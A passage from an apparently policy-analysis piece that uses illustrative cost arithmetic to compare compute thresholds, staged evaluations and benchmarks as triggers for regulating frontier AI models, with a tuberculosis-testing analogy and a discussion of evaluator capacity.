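- $2 million to oversee one covered model

Assume for now that a full evaluation is never wrong. The table leaves out the harm from missed models.

| Design | Full evaluations | Models covered | Dangerous models missed | Screening | Oversight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 30 | 2 | $0.2 million | $60 million | $60.2 million |
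| Evaluate every model | 200 | 8 | 0 | $100 million | $16 million | $116 million |
| Compute, then evaluation | 30 | 6 | 2 | $15.2 million | $12 million | $27.2 million |

With compute alone, $48 million of the oversight goes to harmless models. Evaluating every model avoids that but costs $96 million in evaluations of harmless models. The staged design, compute and then evaluation, misses the same two models as compute alone at less than half the cost, so with these inputs it is the better of the two whatever the value of H.

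### When a second test pays for itself

A second test requires one evaluation for every flagged model, and it saves the cost of overseeing the harmless ones. In the example it pays if:

30 × evaluation cost < 24 × oversight cost

which is the same as:

evaluation cost ÷ oversight cost < 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8

The 0.8 is the share of flagged models that are false alarms, or 1 minus the precision. The second test costs $0.5 million per model and oversight costs $2 million, a ratio of 0.25, which is far enough below 0.8 that the test is well worth having. The test would no longer save money if oversight cost less than $625,000 per model. If oversight cost only $100,000 per model, compute alone would come to $3.2 million and the staged design to $15.8 million, because each $500,000 test could save at most $100,000 in oversight.

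Compute alone is therefore the better trigger for light duties, while heavy duties justify an evaluation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It finds little downside in requiring developers to register models above a compute threshold, but calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before a law stops anyone from deploying a model.

The rule applies only to duties that begin after the evaluation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft, would have a regulator authorize each large training run and agree on security measures before it starts. An evaluation of the finished model comes too late to spare a harmless developer that work. If $0.5 million of the $2 million went on duties before and during training, all 30 flagged developers would pay it, and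 the staged design would cost $39.2 million. Its saving over compute alone would fall from $33 million to $21 million.

Regulators may not need a full evaluation to clear some false alarms. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly. If a $20,000 review of each flagged model correctly cleared 12 of the 24 harmless ones, such as video generators, compute alone would cost $36.8 million and the staged design $21.8 million. The review saves more under compute alone because each exemption avoids $2 million of oversight, compared with a $0.5 million evaluation in the staged design.

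### How much a missed model has to matter

Evaluating every model costs $88.8 million more than the staged design and catches two more dangerous models. It is the better choice only if:

H > $88.8 million ÷ 2 = $44.4 million

Almost all of that cost comes from searching for dangerous models. Only 2 of the 170 models below the threshold are dangerous, so evaluators have to test 85 models for each dangerous one they find.

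Whether spending $44.4 million is justified depends on the size of the disaster it might prevent. If a missed model might cause $1 billion in damage, the figure in Anthropic's draft bill, the chance of that would have to exceed 4.4% to justify evaluating everything. For a disaster costing $100 billion, a chance of about 1 in 2,250 would be enough. Both figures assume that oversight would certainly prevent the disaster. If it worked only half the time, the chances would have to be twice as high.

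Nobody can estimate such chances well, so the rule will not settle an argument between one person who puts the risk at 1 in 100 and another who puts it at 1 in 100,000. But it shows that they disagree about H, not about the price of an evaluation.

Health economists make the same calculation when they decide who should get an expensive medical test. Xpert, a genetic test for tuberculosis, can be too expensive to give to everyone who might have the disease. *Optimal Triage Test Characteristics to Improve the Cost-Effectiveness of the Xpert MTB/RIF* (van't Hoog, Cobelens and colleagues, 2013) uses a model to compare giving everyone Xpert with giving everyone a hypothetical $5 test first and Xpert only to those who test positive. Among 10,000 people in Uganda, the model estimated that Xpert for everyone would find 912 of 959 cases. If the $5 test picked up 95% of the cases Xpert could detect,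 using it first would find 895 and reduce diagnostic costs by 43%.

Xpert for everyone cost an extra $491 for each additional year of healthy life. A World Health Organization rule put the limit for good value in Uganda at $487, so the two schemes were almost tied. The limits for India and South Africa were higher, and Xpert for everyone was worth the money in both countries.

The case for a cheap first test was stronger when fewer of the people tested had tuberculosis, and in the AI example it is stronger when fewer of the models are dangerous. If only 4 of the 200 models were dangerous, and the threshold flagged 3 of them and the same 24 harmless models, evaluating every model would make sense only if H exceeded $88.3 million.

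Two differences make mistakes more serious for AI. In the tuberculosis model, most patients whom the cheap test missed came back for another test after three months, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. Researchers had measured Xpert's accuracy against laboratory cultures, but AI evaluators have no such reference test.

### Adding a benchmark below the threshold

A benchmark is a much cheaper way to look for the two missed models. Suppose it costs $10,000 per model, and that among the 170 models below the threshold it flags the 2 dangerous ones and 10 harmless ones. The extra costs are:

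- $1.7 million to run the benchmark on 170 models
- $6 million for full evaluations of the 12 it flags
- $4 million to oversee the 2 dangerous models

That comes to $11.7 million, or $5.85 million for each extra dangerous model caught. The whole scheme costs $38.9 million and catches every dangerous model. Evaluating every model would catch the same ones but cost three times as much.

A real benchmark would probably miss some dangerous models, especially those with one narrow skill. If it flagged only one of the two, it would cost an extra $9.2 million to catch that one model. Finding the other by evaluating every model would cost another $79.6 million. Few lawmakers would accept that cost, so in practice the law would catch only those dangerous models below the threshold that the benchmark flags.

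Vanschoren's tiered proposal would drop the compute threshold and start with the benchmark. If the benchmark flagged all 8 dangerous models and 22 harmless ones out of 200, it would cost $33 million, slightly less than using compute and the benchmark together. But developers would get no warning before training, and a dangerous model that scored low on the benchmark would not be flagged, however much compute it had used.

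### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one input at a time. Costs are in millions of dollars, and the number of dangerous models missed is in brackets. Fractions are averages over many years.

| Assumption | Compute alone | Evaluate every model | Compute, then evaluation | Same, plus benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 60.2 (2) | 116 (0) | 27.2 (2) | 38.9 (0) |
| Evaluation misses 10% of dangerous models | 60.2 (2) | 114.4 (0.8) | 26.0 (2.6) | 37.3 (0.8) |
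| Threshold flags only 4 of the 8 | 56.2 (4) | 116 (0) | 22.2 (4) | 38.9 (0) |
| 2,000 models instead of 200 | 62.0 (2) | 1,016 (0) | 29.0 (2) | 112.3 (0) |
| Evaluation costs $1.9 million | 60.2 (2) | 396 (0) | 69.2 (2) | 97.7 (0) |
| Only 50 evaluations available | 60.2 (2) | 29 (6) | 27.2 (2) | 38.9 (0) |

If the evaluation misses 10% of dangerous models, the staged design exempts some that a compute trigger alone would have covered. Compared with that trigger, it saves $34.2 million a year but misses 0.6 more dangerous models a year, or one for every $57 million saved. A lawmaker could reduce that risk by keeping light duties, such as incident reporting, on flagged models that pass the evaluation. At $100,000 per model, this would cost about $2.5 million a year and give the regulator a chance to notice a mistake.

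Evaluations can also wrongly find harmless models dangerous. If this happened to 5% of harmless models, evaluating all 200 models would put about 10 harmless ones under the law, more than the number of dangerous ones, and add $19.2 million in oversight costs. The staged design would add only $2.4 million, because it tests far fewer harmless models.

As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models. If it flags only half of them, the totals in the table become misleading. Compute alone and the staged design look cheaper than before, but only because they oversee fewer dangerous models. The value of H at which evaluating everything beats the staged design falls from $44.4 million to about $23.5 million. If the benchmark finds all four models that the threshold misses, it also becomes more cost-effective, at about $4.2 million per extra dangerous model found.

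The number of models greatly affects the cost. Suppose the other 1,800 models are all harmless and below the threshold. Evaluating every model would then cost over $1 billion. At the same error rate, the benchmark would flag about 117 harmless models instead of 10, raising the cost of each extra catch from $5.85 million to about $42 million. Lawmakers could exclude most of the additional models by requiring the benchmark only above a low compute threshold.

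### When evaluators are scarce

More money does not always increase evaluation capacity quickly. If evaluators could test only 50 models a year and chose them at random from all 200, they would find 2 of the 8 dangerous ones on average. Although the law would formally cover every dangerous model, in practice it would miss three quarters of them, more than a compute trigger alone would miss.

The staged design needs only 30 evaluations, and the benchmark adds 12, so both fit within the limit. The order in which evaluators test models matters more than the budget:

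| Models | Evaluations needed to find one dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Above the compute threshold | 5 |
| Below it, flagged by the benchmark | 6 |
| Below it, chosen at random | 85 |

After testing the 30 models above the threshold, evaluators would have 20 evaluations left. If they used these on randomly chosen models below the threshold, they would find one additional dangerous model about every four years. If they instead used 12 of them on models flagged by the benchmark, they would find two every year.

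Growth could still use up the spare capacity, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will rise every year. If the threshold in the example flagged 60 models a year and one in five was still dangerous, evaluators could test only 50, leaving 10 untested, including 2 dangerous ones on average. The law would need a rule for those 10. Covering them until they were tested would cost up to $20 million in oversight, most of it wasted on harmless models. Exempting them would cost nothing at first but would leave the 2 dangerous models without oversight.

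Such a limit is realistic. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialized nonprofits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest, has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is less than the $100 million it would cost to evaluate all 200 models. The US government's testing unit is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) calls it "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader.

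Hiring more staff would not remove every limit on evaluations. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators say they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. A regulator could double its staff and still complete few additional thorough evaluations unless the law also required developers to give evaluators more time and access.

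### How the invented costs compare with real ones

The $0.5 million for a full evaluation is close to the combined upper estimates for expert red-teaming, repeated agent tests and a human baseline, about $464,000. It does not include a controlled trial. If a law required a trial for every flagged model and each evaluation cost $1.9 million, as the largest biology trial did, the ratio of evaluation cost to oversight cost would be 0.95. That is above the break-even point of 0.8, so the staged design would cost more than a compute trigger alone, because identifying false alarms would cost more than exempting them saved.

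Assuming that every evaluation costs the same also exaggerates the cost of testing many models, because evaluators can reuse some materials. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten flaws would cost $0.5 million to $1 million, or about $17,000 to $33,000 per model if evaluators used them to test 30 models. Evaluators could reuse the flaws until software makers fixed them or the models became too capable for the test to be useful.

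The $10,000 price for the benchmark is plausible if it covers a few automated tests. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of how AI agents operate computers, puts the cost of one full run on GPT-6 Astra at $3,003. Cheaper substitutes may work for some purposes. *PACE* (2026) found that 100 questions chosen from ordinary benchmarks could predict models' scores on agent benchmarks well, even for models that weren't used to choose the questions. Staff time could cost more than computing. Hobbhahn and colleagues would allow 18 days of skilled work for six benchmarks, which would cost $14,400 at $100 an hour. Adding their $6,000 limit for running the tests would bring the price per model to about $20,000 and raise the cost of each extra catch in the example from $5.85 million to $6.7 million.

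The $1,000 compute check assumes that developers open their records to the regulator. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it could not rule out that 22 models it thought were probably below 10^25 FLOP were above it. A regulator without records would therefore make more mistakes near the threshold, however much it spent. Even raising the price of the check to $20,000 per model would add only $3.8 million to the cost of the staged design.

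Oversight is the input with the widest range, because it could mean publishing a web page or delaying a product for months. Whether a second test is worth having also depends on the cost of these duties, so lawmakers should estimate that cost before they choose a trigger.

The example leaves out the cost of waiting for a result. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, added this cost to a model of chemical safety testing. They found that a test's speed had a large effect on its value, and that a faster test could be worth more even if it reduced uncertainty less. Suppose that each evaluation delays an AI release by a month and costs the developer $1 million in lost sales, while the duties cause no delay. Each evaluation then costs $1.5 million in total. The staged design would cost $57.2 million,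 barely less than compute alone, and H would have to exceed $129.4 million to justify evaluating everything. Developers could avoid some of the delay by giving evaluators a nearly finished version of the model.
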